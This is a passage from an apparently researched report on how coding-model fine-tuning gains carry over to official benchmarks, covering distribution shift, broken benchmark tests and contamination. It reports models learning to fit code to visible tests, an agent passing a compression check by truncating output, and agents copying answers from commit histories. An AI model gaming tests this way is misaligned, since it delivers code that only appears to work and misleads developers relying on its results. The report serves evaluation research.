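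The behaviour also spread to ordinary programming. Khalifa and colleagues gave the trained models HumanEval problems with up to three tests visible, and used another model to look for solutions fitted to those tests. Among the Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solutions that passed the visible tests, the share fitted to them rose from 4% before any of this training to 41% after it. Most such solutions would fail an official run with hidden tests.

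## Training tasks that differ from benchmark tasks

Even with thorough tests and no reward hacking, a gain on the training tasks may not raise the official benchmark score if the benchmark's tasks are of a different kind (distribution shift).

Suppose a developer generates Python exercises by varying the sentence "Return the sum of the even numbers in a list". The generator replaces "sum" with "count" or "largest", and "even" with "negative" or "above 10". These exercises could differ from benchmark tasks in at least six ways.

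| What differs | Generated exercise | Possible benchmark task |
|---|---|---|
| Template | One sentence pattern | Descriptions by many different people |
| Difficulty | A single loop | An algorithm the model has to work out |
| Length | Three lines | A hundred lines or more |
| Input and output | Function arguments and a return value | Text from stdin, printed answer |
| Library or language | Plain Python | A data library, or C++ |
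| Scope | One function | Several files in a repository |

The developer sets aside 500 generated exercises, and the trained model solves all of them. By a common rule of thumb, three divided by the number of tasks gives an upper limit on the failure rate, so the developer can be 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than 0.6% of exercises from this generator. But the held-out exercises match the training exercises in every row of the table, so the result is almost no evidence of how the model will do on tasks that differ from them. The official score could still be 10% or 90%. Holding out 5,000 exercises would lower the 0.6% limit but wouldn't help predict the official score.

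### High scores on synthetic holdouts

One early experiment had this problem despite a fairly careful holdout. In *Unlock the Correlation between Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2024) wrote 100 short Python functions and made longer tasks by chaining two to four of them, feeding each function's output into the next. They split the functions into three sets and built the test chains from a set that the training chains never used, but the model still saw every function by itself during training.

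A model with 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the single functions plus only 50 chains, solved 54.7% of the test chains but did poorly on HumanEval and MBPP. Adding reinforcement learning on new chains raised its score on the test chains to about 77.5%. With reinforcement learning alone, the model did much worse on the chains but kept its HumanEval and MBPP scores.

The prompts were in Chinese. When Chen and colleagues translated the single-function prompts into English and left the test prompts in Chinese, that change alone lowered the score on the test chains from 54.7% to 12.6%. HumanEval and MBPP are in English, so language may also partly explain the poor results there.

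The gap between holdout and benchmark scores is even wider in a small experiment from June 2026. In *SamatNext v0.2-B*, Zharassov (2026) trained a 356-million-parameter model on several stages of Python exercises. The last stage used templates and a larger model's answers. The model solved 100% of the held-out exercises from that stage but only 12% of a subset of HumanEval. An ordinary Transformer of the same size reached up to 97.6% on the holdout and 8% on HumanEval. Zharassov describes the perfect score as mastery of "a bounded, structured template space".

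The prompt wrapper also differed between the exercises and HumanEval. The HumanEval wrapper added instructions to write the complete function and return only code. This difference probably isn't the whole explanation, because the model also scored 12% on a set of tricky syntax exercises with the plain wrapper. The model is also tiny, and might have scored poorly on HumanEval after any training of this length.

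Zharassov doesn't report a HumanEval score from before the last stage, so we don't know whether that stage raised or lowered it. The experiment is good evidence that a model can score perfectly on a holdout set and very low on the official benchmark, but it is weaker evidence about transfer, because measuring transfer requires comparing gains.

### A large gain that mostly stayed on one benchmark

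A developer can make a holdout more demanding by keeping whole families of tasks out of training. Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026) did this in *RLPF* with PerfCodeBench, where each task is to rewrite a slow program so that it runs faster. They trained Qwen3-32B with reinforcement learning on 1,413 tasks and tested it on 306 tasks from other families.

Their reward has two parts. A failed program gets between −0.05 and 0.10, depending on whether it compiles, runs and finishes. A correct program gets at least 0.15, and more if it is fast. The main measure of speed is

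(original time − new time) / (original time − expert's time)

with results below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits. A program that takes 6 seconds, where the original took 10 and an expert's version takes 2, scores 0.5. Small bonuses reward beating the original and matching the expert.

On the test families, the share of correct programs rose from 11.1% to 54.6%. On EffiBench-X, a separate benchmark of efficient code, correctness hardly changed. On problems that the model solved both before and after training, the new programs were 3.9% faster on average and won 57.9% of the comparisons with the old ones. Jing and colleagues call this gain modest and don't establish that it is statistically significant.

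The error counts may explain why so little of the 43-point gain in correctness carried over. PerfCodeBench requires a complete replacement source file inside a JSON object. The model's answers failed at the compile stage on 266 of the 306 tasks before training and on 131 afterwards. Of the programs that compiled, 85% were correct before training and 95% after. So most of the gain came from producing files that compiled, and Jing and colleagues attribute much of that to learning the expected format. Learning that format wouldn't necessarily raise scores on a benchmark that uses a different one.

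Many of the 306 test tasks are also variants of each other. Ten families of variants account for 143 tasks, and the trained model solved 141 of these but only 26 of the other 163 (16%). The test families were new to the model, but its high score depends on these ten. A model that learns to handle one task in a family can often handle the rest.

### Synthetic contest problems

*X-Coder* trained only on synthetic problems and got large gains on LiveCodeBench. A language model first extracted programming concepts from 10,000 real contest solutions and expanded them into a much larger tree. Another model then combined compatible concepts into new problems. No real problem, solution or test went directly into the training data, but the models that wrote the data had presumably trained on many real ones.

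The researchers reduced several of the differences in the table above from the start. They wrote problems in the style of three contest sites, some with long stories and others with short specifications. As in LiveCodeBench, some problems asked for a function and others for a whole program. The researchers also removed the 37% of problems that GPT-5 could never solve, because they thought most were badly specified.

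The researchers ran several models' solutions on each test input and used the most common answer as the expected output. People checked a sample of 150 tasks and found that about 87% of the outputs were right. The researchers fine-tuned on worked solutions to 200,000 problems, then used reinforcement learning on 40,000.

For Qwen3.5-4B, this raised the LiveCodeBench score from 39.7% to 65.6% on version 5 and from 37.0% to 58.8% on version 6. These runs limited each reply to about 32,000 tokens. The researchers also tested the same models with a limit of 80,000.

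| Stage | v5, 32,000 tokens | v6, 32,000 tokens | v5, 80,000 tokens | v6, 80,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7 | 37.0 | 63.1 | 55.8 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 63.0 | 54.6 | 63.2 | 55.3 |
| After reinforcement learning | 65.6 | 58.8 | 67.3 | 61.8 |

With the longer limit, the total gain shrinks from 26 points to 4 on version 5, and from 22 to 6 on version 6. Supervised fine-tuning adds almost nothing at that limit. Most of the gain measured at 32,000 tokens therefore came from learning to finish within that limit, since the original model could already solve many of these problems with the longer one. This improvement is useful, and it would legitimately raise the score on an official run with a 32,000-token limit. But a developer should expect only a small gain on a benchmark that allows long replies.

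Older models gained more. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, which doesn't normally reason at length, went from 17.5% to 62.9% on version 5. Supervised fine-tuning alone took it to 60.3% when the training solutions were long ones from DeepSeek-R1, but only to 43.1% when they were shorter ones from another model to the same 200,000 problems. So a large part of the gain came from the teacher's reasoning rather than from the new problems themselves.

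Supervised fine-tuning also raised the same 7-billion-parameter model's scores on other benchmarks, by 10 points on MBPP+ and 32 points on Codeforces problems. Reinforcement learning then added 2.6 points on LiveCodeBench version 5 but slightly lowered the model's scores on MBPP+ and Codeforces. The 14-billion-parameter model gained about three points on Codeforces from reinforcement learning, so this stage may transfer better in stronger models, but the small differences make it hard to be sure.

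### Expert-written tasks for a strong agent

Surge AI, a company that sells training data, reported the broadest transfer in October 2026. Mehta and colleagues trained Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 tasks that experts had written. In 1,000 of them, the agent changes a real repository in response to a detailed request. The other 700 are command-line jobs that end in a specific deliverable. Their partial-credit reward, written as a formula, is

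R = G × (requested checks passed / requested checks)

where G is 1 if every test of existing behaviour still passes, and 0 otherwise. Command-line tasks have no tests of existing behaviour, so for them G is always 1. With those checks hidden and no reference solution, the agent has to decide for itself what to test.

Mehta and colleagues fixed one harness for each of six benchmarks and used it both before and after training.

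| Benchmark | Difference from the training tasks | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Same format | 60.1 | 64.8 | +4.7 |
| DeepSWE | Larger features to add | 31.0 | 43.4 | +12.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Same format, new harness | 67.4 | 82.0 | +14.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | Harder tasks, open internet | 1.4 | 12.1 | +10.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | Revised Terminal-Bench 3 | 0.0 | 7.6 | +7.6 |
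| SWE-Marathon | Whole systems that take hours to build, new harness | 5.0 | 25.0 | +20.0 |

They checked every training task against all six benchmarks and found none that overlapped with a benchmark task or was derived from one. They collected all the training tasks before the release of DeepSWE, SWE-Marathon and the two later versions of Terminal-Bench, so copied tasks can't explain the gains on those four benchmarks. They fixed the final checkpoint in advance and tuned no settings on the benchmarks.

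The evidence for transfer to new harnesses is thinner than the table suggests. SWE-Marathon has only 20 tasks, and the gain there is from one solved task to five, which could be chance. For Terminal-Bench 2.1, the score before training is a public one, and Mehta and colleagues didn't run the original model themselves. Differences in how the two runs were set up could account for some of the 14.6 points. (Another public baseline, for DeepSWE, was 4.5 points higher than their own run of the original model, so the gain in the table is the more cautious figure.)

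Mehta and colleagues also tried to find out what the model had learned. They looked at the original model's 83 failed DeepSWE attempts and found that most were close to success. The median failure passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature, and 84% of the failures broke no existing behaviour.

They then read pairs of attempts at the same tasks from before and after training. In one pair, for a web-server task with 20 requirements, the original model built nearly the whole feature but defined two functions outside the object that was supposed to contain them, and it passed 121 of 137 tests. The trained model put the functions inside the object and passed all 137.

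The other reported failures are similar. The original model wrote and tested a feature for only one of the two forms of function definition that the specification required. It stopped a website's layout from shifting, partly by deleting components it had been told to keep. It also wrongly treated a two-dimensional physics problem as one-dimensional, then checked its solver against data built on the same assumption. The trained model instead chose a two-dimensional solution, worked out the matching input, and used the pair to test its solver.

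Mehta and colleagues conclude from these cases that the model learned "a way of finishing work" more than new technical knowledge. This would help explain why it improved on such different benchmarks. It also fits the group's earlier finding that training on long office tasks, with no software engineering, raised a model's SWE-Bench Pro score from 20.5% to 26.3%.

A small change in habits could matter a lot for a strong model when a task has many requirements. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and the model meets each one independently with probability 0.95. It completes the task 0.95²⁰ = 36% of the time. If training raises the probability to 0.98, the completion rate rises to 67%. A weaker model that goes from 0.70 to 0.73 still almost never completes the task. The training may therefore have worked partly because Kimi K2.7 Code was already close to solving many of the tasks.

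Reading the attempts gives less convincing evidence about causes. The pairs came only from tasks that the original model failed and the trained one passed, so the trained model was bound to look better in them. The original model would probably have passed some of these tasks on a second run, without any training. Mehta and colleagues connect each new habit to a property of the tasks or the reward, but they trained only one model and never removed any of those properties to test its effect.

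### Supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning

The 2024 experiment with chained functions suggests that reinforcement learning protects a model's other abilities better than supervised fine-tuning does. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, training it to fix issues from public GitHub projects and excluding every repository in SWE-bench.

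Their reward measures how closely the text of the model's patch matches the patch that developers accepted, on a scale from 0 to 1, without running any tests. A badly formatted answer gets −1. A correct fix that looks different from the accepted one therefore gets a low reward. For comparison, they trained a second model by supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions to problems from the same source, mixed with general coding and conversation data.

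On SWE-bench Verified, with the right files already in the prompt and one attempt per issue, the original model solved 5.4%, the supervised model 29.6% and the reinforcement-learning model 34.8%. Format explains much of the rise, because only 12.2% of the original model's edits were in the required format, compared with about 96% for both trained models. The difference between the two trained models is more informative, since they followed the format almost equally often. (Wei and colleagues' headline score of 41.0% comes from a procedure that generates 500 patches for each issue and chooses one.)

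They also tested all three models on tasks other than fixing issues.

| Benchmark | Original | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (short functions) | 76.2 | 73.2 | 79.9 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard, instructions (library use) | 28.4 | 25.7 | 28.4 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard, completion | 29.1 | 24.3 | 29.1 |
| CRUXEval, predict a program's input | 60.5 | 68.4 | 71.6 |
| CRUXEval, predict a program's output | 61.9 | 75.1 | 75.5 |
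| MATH, strict answer format | 63.2 | 54.0 | 73.7 |
| MATH, lenient answer format | 70.9 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 86.5 | 85.3 | 86.8 |

The reinforcement-learning model didn't get worse on any of these benchmarks. It didn't improve at using libraries, though the paper lists that among its improvements. The supervised model got worse at writing functions and using libraries, and better at predicting what programs do. Its nine-point loss on MATH becomes a gain of nearly one point when the harness accepts a second answer format, so the loss came from not following the required format.

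Wei and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning teaches general reasoning while supervised fine-tuning narrows the model. However, the two models they compared also learned from different data, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the data. The reinforcement learning model learned from its own attempts at real issues, while the supervised model learned from a mixture of three datasets, including solutions that the original model had written.

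More recent experiments show that supervised fine-tuning can transfer well. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long, verified solutions. Its LiveCodeBench score rose from 37.5% to 55.1%, although the training data had no programming problems. The same amount of programming data raised it to 66.9%, so mathematics gave about 60% of the gain. (Some of both gains may again be a matter of format.)

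The quality of the solutions mattered a great deal. The same model's LiveCodeBench score fell to 20.4% when it was trained on lower-quality mathematics solutions. The length of training also mattered, because scores on tasks unlike the training data often dropped at first, then recovered and passed the starting level. Replies were longest around the time of the drop, and the models often kept exploring approaches that led nowhere. A developer who stopped training during the drop would have concluded that the training didn't transfer.

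This makes the older comparisons harder to interpret. The supervised models in the chained-function experiment and in SWE-RL might have done better if they had been trained longer or on different solutions. In *X-Coder*, most of the 7-billion-parameter model's gains on other benchmarks came from the supervised stage, which also complicates the idea that transfer comes from reinforcement learning. I think the quality of the worked solutions probably matters more than the choice between supervised training and reinforcement learning, at least for models that don't yet reason well. Reinforcement learning seems to have more to add for a model that already reasons well, such as Qwen3.5-4B with a generous token limit.

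### Variety, scale and the starting model

The best-controlled evidence is on task variety. *X-Coder* compared three training sets of 64,000 solutions each, with one solution to each of 64,000 problems, four to each of 16,000, or eight to each of 8,000. The LiveCodeBench score rose with the number of problems. It also rose when the total number of solutions wasn't fixed, from 43.7% at 32,000 problems to over 60% at 200,000.

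More problems of the same kind may not help in reinforcement learning. Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, trained Qwen3-8B-Base on either 25,000 or 81,000 real contest problems, and progress levelled off early in both cases. With the same amount of training, the smaller set plus 20,000 synthetic problems gave better results than the larger set on most LiveCodeBench measures.

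Two differences between their synthetic problems and the real ones might explain this. A language model wrote each problem from an existing piece of code, then revised it over several rounds. It made the problem harder if a test model solved it more than 65% of the time, and easier if the test model never solved it. This produced easier and harder versions of the same task, so a model that failed on one version could still learn from another.

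Sancaktar and colleagues also found that training on problems based on random snippets from open-source projects worked better than training on problems based on solutions to the real contest questions, even when they matched the two sets for difficulty. This suggests that variety helped independently of difficulty. Some of the benefit carried over to mathematics benchmarks, clearly for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B but less clearly for Qwen3-8B-Base.

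Across the studies, the number of training tasks alone poorly predicts benchmark gains. Surge AI's 1,700 tasks improved scores on six benchmarks, while 81,000 contest problems soon stopped helping a smaller model. But task counts don't fairly measure how much there is to learn, since one of Surge AI's tasks may contain 20 requirements and take an agent many steps.

The strength of the starting model also affects transfer. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* trained Qwen3-8B-Base and the 14-billion-parameter version on the same mathematics solutions. The smaller model's LiveCodeBench score rose by only 1.9 points, compared with 17.6 for the larger model. The paper suggests that weaker models copy the length of the solutions without learning to check their work or backtrack after a mistake.

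Comparisons between the other studies can't isolate any of these factors, because the models differed in several ways at once. The two models that did worst outside their own exercises had 0.36 and 1.5 billion parameters, and both trained on narrow, generated tasks. The model with the broadest gains had a trillion parameters and trained on varied tasks written by experts, using reinforcement learning with partial credit.

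Hidden graders are another plausible cause, but none of these studies isolated their effect. Because the checks were hidden, Mehta and colleagues' agents couldn't write code to fit them, which was the main shortcut in the experiments with visible tests. But hiding tests doesn't broaden a narrow set of tasks, so the contest problems in the Sancaktar experiments could still stop helping after a while even if their tests were perfectly hidden.

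The evidence on bugs has a similar gap. A developer can easily produce repository tasks by breaking working code and asking the model to repair it. Such a bug is usually local, and existing tests often cover the broken behaviour. A real issue may be vague, involve several files, or ask for a new feature. SWE-RL trained on real issues and Surge AI on newly written requests, but neither compared its tasks with inserted bugs. To measure the difference, a developer could train one copy of a model on inserted bugs and another on an equal number of real issues from the same repositories, then test both on real issues from other projects.

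## Faulty tests and leaked answers in official benchmarks

This report has so far used the official score to judge whether a gain is real. But faults in an official benchmark can hide a real gain or raise the score of a model that hasn't become any better at programming.

### Tests that check more than the task asks for

SWE-bench takes each task's tests from the merged pull request that resolved the issue. Those tests were written to check one particular solution, and the issue doesn't always mention everything they check.

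OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python classes. The issue asks for the diagrams to show type hints. The accepted solution added a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports it by name:

```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
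```

The test file imports `get_annotation`, a name the issue never mentions. A model could make the diagrams show type hints correctly with a helper called `read_type_hint`, but Python would stop at the import line and run none of the tests in the file.

Another task concerns `nthroot_mod`, a function in the mathematics library SymPy. It looks for whole numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. If a is a multiple of p, x = 0 is a solution, but according to the issue, the function leaves it out. The pull request fixed this bug and two others, and its tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the bug described in the issue but failed the tests for the other two.

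OpenAI calls the pyreverse tests narrow, because they require one specific implementation, and the SymPy tests wide, because they require extra functionality. Both kinds produce false negatives. ("Wide" is a slightly unfortunate word, since it suggests tests that let too much through.)

### OpenAI's two audits

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores because of such tests and contamination. It had audited the 138 of the 500 tasks that its model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they found. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults: 35.5% had narrow tests, 18.8% had wide tests, and 5.1% had other problems.

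The audit covered only tasks that gave o3 trouble, so the 59.4% amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. o3 consistently passed the other 362, so their tests accept at least some solutions, though they may be too lenient. If no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the best model's score at the time (80.9%). Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which tracks scores, now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

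OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automated filter examined the prompts, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task inside its repository, where they could run the tests and check whether nearby code resolved apparent ambiguities. A researcher made the final decision. Separately, five software engineers reviewed every flagged task. The agents and the researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the public tasks), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI summarises this as about 30%.

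Models can pass some broken tasks. The best model had scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, or about 587 tasks. Only 482 tasks remain without the 249 that the engineers judged broken, so the model must have passed at least 105 of those. Some broken tasks have lenient tests. The engineers chose poor test coverage as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents' figure was 4.1%. On other broken tasks, a model can sometimes guess an unstated requirement from the surrounding code, or remember it.

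Other audits found fewer broken tasks. On the LessWrong page *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, someone who had audited the whole set reported that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable and that an issue raised in the benchmark's repository had received no reply. *One to More, More to One* (2026) excluded a task only if an audit had published evidence about that specific task, which removed 113 tasks (15%). The estimates probably differ mostly because the auditors required different amounts of proof. None of the estimates is a firm upper limit, and OpenAI's two detailed reviews didn't cover the 445 tasks that its filter had passed.

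SWE-Bench Pro's task descriptions already included a block of requirements meant to prevent this problem, but such blocks are hard to write. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) tried the same repair on SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks built from pull requests. The researchers accepted a repair only if two models agreed that the new text didn't give away the solution and the task then passed a fresh audit. Only 184 of 588 attempts succeeded.

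Training on pull-request tasks with faults like SWE-Gym's rewards the model for guessing names and details that maintainers happened to choose. If the official benchmark comes from similar projects, better guessing could also raise the official score. None of the audits measured how often this happens.

### When the missing detail is a name

The prompts in *InfraDev* (2026), a benchmark of changes to AI infrastructure software, normally state the interfaces that the tests use. For the tasks from one project, Megatron-LM, the researchers replaced these prompts with the original pull-request descriptions. GPT-6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro then solved no tasks, whereas the best result with the full prompts was 52.6%. A fine-tuned model could therefore improve a lot and still score zero with the original descriptions. The descriptions probably left out more than interface names, so the experiment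 doesn't measure the effect of missing names alone.

A missing name can be the agent's mistake rather than a fault in the test. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents add features to a project over several stages, and hidden tests check each stage. Of the names missing from the agents' code, 44.1% were in the specification for the current stage and another 30.5% were in the specification for an earlier one, so the agents had overlooked or forgotten roughly three quarters of them.

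Tests that expect names the task doesn't state can also make contamination look worse than it is. *ALIAS* (2026) tests models on TLA+, a language for describing how a system should behave. The researchers renamed things in the tasks to measure how much the models relied on memory. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell by 10.4 points when the grader looked for particular names, some of which the task didn't state, but by only 3.1 points when the grader checked behaviour and ignored names. GPT-5's score fell by 2.4 points with the first grader and didn't fall with the second. Most of the apparent loss therefore came from names the models could no longer guess or remember, and their specifications were nearly as good as before.

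Listing every required name in the prompt is the obvious remedy, but in TLA+ the list also reveals which properties to write, and choosing them is part of the task. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) studies the same trade-off for code repositories. It compares several kinds of hint, including bare declarations, which show the model the interface but not how the code behind it should work.

### Official tests that accept wrong work

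Tests that check too little cause trouble in training rewards, and official benchmarks have them too. One task in DeepSWE, a benchmark with tests that engineers wrote specially for it, asked an agent to make some compressed data smaller. The tests compared only the lengths, so the agent's code passed by cutting off the end of a valid compressed file, even though no program could decompress the result.

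A subtler case involves assigning an array to itself in reverse order. Suppose the array `a` is [1, 2, 3] and the program runs `a[::-1] = a`, which should turn it into [3, 2, 1]. The agent's code copied one element at a time within the same array. It first wrote 1 into the last position, overwriting the 3 before reading it, so the result was [1, 2, 1]. The official tests always assigned from a separate array, so they never triggered the bug.

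Both examples come from *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a system that looks for mistakes in runs that have already passed. An AI agent breaks the task description into individual requirements, checks the submitted code against them, and writes a new test for each suspected violation. Each test must pass on the benchmark's reference solution and fail on the submission. If a second agent confirms that the description requires the tested behaviour, the test refutes the run.

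| Benchmark | Passing runs | Refuted | Share refuted | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 45.7% | 25.8% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 | 18.2% | 64.7% | 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 | 53.6% | 35.4% | 16.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 | 7.6% | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 751 | 219 | 29.2% | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| All | 4,487 | 1,545 | 34.4% | 50.6% | 33.2% |

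The headline figure of 34.4% mostly reflects DeepSWE, which supplied 80% of the refuted runs. The SWE-Marathon figure covers only two tasks. The rows also aren't directly comparable, because the runs on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro came from one model and the others came from several.

The scores in the last column are also corrected only downward, because Yao and colleagues audited only passing runs. Some of the failed runs on SWE-Bench Pro were presumably correct programs that narrow tests had rejected.

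How strictly to read a task description is also a matter of judgement. A reduced version of the system audits a few runs per task and applies the resulting tests to the others. It refuted 64% of the passing DeepSWE runs, but the full audit agreed with only about half of those refutations. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to vague task descriptions. Vague descriptions may also explain why they refuted 29% of passing runs on SWE-Bench Pro, while OpenAI's engineers named poor coverage as the main fault in only 9.4% of the tasks. A single missed edge case is enough to refute a run, but an engineer might not call the whole task broken because of it.

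Still, other work supports the general finding. *InfraDev* added hidden checks to its own official tests, and 33 of the 102 submissions that had passed (32%) then failed.

Adding tests can also make a lenient benchmark too strict. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes SWE-ABS, a project that used the reference patches to strengthen the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The project's developers inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 where the new tests required details peculiar to the reference patch. After they revised or removed those tests, the stronger suites rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before, about 20%.

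### What broken tasks do to a gain

Suppose that correct work can't pass 30% of a benchmark's tasks, and that the model scores zero on them both before and after fine-tuning. Only the other 70% can show an improvement, so

official gain = 0.7 × gain on sound tasks

and a ten-point gain on the sound tasks appears as seven points. The proportional gain doesn't change. A rise from 40% to 50% on the sound tasks appears as a rise from 28% to 35%, and both are improvements of a quarter.

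Impossible tasks therefore shrink a gain but can't reduce it to almost nothing by themselves, unless the model is already close to the maximum possible score. A model that solves 95% of the sound tasks has an official score of 66.5% and can gain at most 3.5 points more. A small model at 20% has plenty of room to improve. Broken tasks also don't fully explain why Surge AI's agent gained only 4.7 points on SWE-Bench Pro. Dividing that gain by 0.7, the share of sound tasks, gives 6.7 points, which is still only about half the agent's gain on DeepSWE.

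Some broken tasks can still be passed, as the 80.3% score on SWE-Bench Pro proves. The engineers' labels suggest that about 66% of tasks are sound, 25% are likely to reject correct work, and 9% are likely to accept incomplete work. The table combines these shares with invented pass rates to compare two models. One becomes better at programming, while the other only learns some of the unstated names, perhaps because its training data included later versions of the same projects.

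| Kind of task | Share | Better at programming | Learns unstated names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 66% | 50% → 60% | 50% → 50% |
| Rejects correct work | 25% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 20% |
| Accepts incomplete work | 9% | 80% → 85% | 80% → 80% |
| Official score | | 40.2% → 47.3% | 40.2% → 45.2% |

The official gains are about seven and five points, and nobody could tell from the totals that only one model had improved.

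Removing faulty tasks can change a score considerably. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) recalculated the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard without the tasks its system had flagged. One agent that uses Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 79.2% to 84.1% without the tasks that had major faults, and to 90.8% without those that had minor faults as well. However, the system flagged tasks using records of agents' runs, and an auditor that looks for task faults to explain failed runs will tend to remove tasks the agents failed, so the 90.8% is probably too high.

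Repairing a benchmark's faults changes its rankings less than its scores. Terminal-Bench's maintainers repaired 28 faults in version 2.0 to make version 2.1. Twelve had appeared only after release, for example because software that a task depended on had changed. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) compared 19 agents on the two versions and found a rank correlation of 0.958, although individual scores changed by up to 12 points and some agents moved by up to three places.

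That stability is reassuring for anyone who wants to know roughly which agents are strongest. It doesn't help a developer much, because a model and its fine-tuned version often score close together, and a repair can reverse a close comparison. A developer who scored the original model on version 2.0 and the fine-tuned one on version 2.1 could also mistake the effect of the repairs for a gain from fine-tuning.

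### How answers reach the model

Matton, Sherborne and colleagues (2024), in *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*, describe three ways a benchmark can contaminate a model. The first is direct copying. They searched public GitHub repositories for the HumanEval prompts and found each one at least 43 times, with a median of 99. Developers who collect code from GitHub will collect these copies too. Companies that sell access to a model can also take in benchmark tasks if outsiders test the model on them and the companies later train on samples of customers' requests.

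Filters catch some leaked answers, but most look for matching text. They can miss a copied program with renamed variables. They can also mistake different tasks for the same one, since "return true if string is float" and "return true if string is verb" differ by one word.

Benchmark answers also leak through synthetic data, which matters more for fine-tuning because a developer may never use the benchmark directly. The developer asks a strong model to write thousands of exercises. HumanEval appeared many times in that model's training data, and some of the exercises it writes are reworded HumanEval problems. Matton and colleagues found many close matches in evol-instruct, a popular set of about 110,000 synthetic examples. When they added it to the training data for one of Cohere's models, the HumanEval score rose by 9% and the MBPP score by 2%.

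The model's score didn't change on Less Basic Python Problems (LBPP), a new benchmark used to check whether it had really improved. LBPP has 161 problems in the style of HumanEval, written by people with experience of competitive programming. The writers weren't allowed to copy from the web or from a language model, and reviewers rejected about a third of the proposed problems for being unoriginal, too easy or ambiguous.

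This is what contamination would look like, but there is another possible explanation. The writers kept only problems that a strong Cohere model had failed to solve, so LBPP is harder than HumanEval by design. Training on easy exercises might honestly improve a model at easy problems and do nothing for hard ones. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic data may simply cover most of the short, simple problems that anyone could write. In either case, the HumanEval gain says little about harder programming. (Their third route is choosing between versions of a model by benchmark score, which leaks information without any copying.)

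SWE-bench has a contamination problem because its tasks come from well-known public projects. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task in SWE-bench Verified for up to 15 turns, varying the prompts to elicit memorized details. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced details of some reference patches. Gemini gave the corrected pattern for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change when given only the task's identifier. GPT-5 had the answers and could have given hints, but a separate judge model checked the strongest cases for this. OpenAI published examples but no overall rate, so the test shows that the models had seen some tasks, not how much this raised their scores.

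Contamination gives models a greater advantage when tests are narrow. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had considered nearly impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description doesn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. A model without that information could write equally good code and fail. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark, slightly more than the six points the best score had gained in the previous six months.

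Answers can also leak during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. An agent can do this without having memorised anything if the harness leaves later commits in the repository. Fine-tuning that taught an agent to search the commit history more often would raise its official score under such a harness.

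### Gains from random rewards

A surprising result about official gains comes from mathematics. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the usual reward for a correct answer with progressively worse ones. The worst gave each attempt a 1 or 0 at random, with equal probability, so it carried no information. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500, a public set of 500 problems, and gained the following after 300 steps.

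| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The model's most common answer | +27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| A coin flip | +21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | +13.8 |

Rewarding a Qwen model's answers at random produced almost three quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers. Random rewards did little or nothing for most models outside the Qwen family, and some of those models got worse.

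Shao and colleagues think training brought out abilities the model already had. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing Python, although it can't run the code. It did this in 65% of its answers before training and in around 90% or more afterwards, whichever of the bad rewards it received. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Other ways of encouraging code, including asking for it in the prompt, also raised the score.

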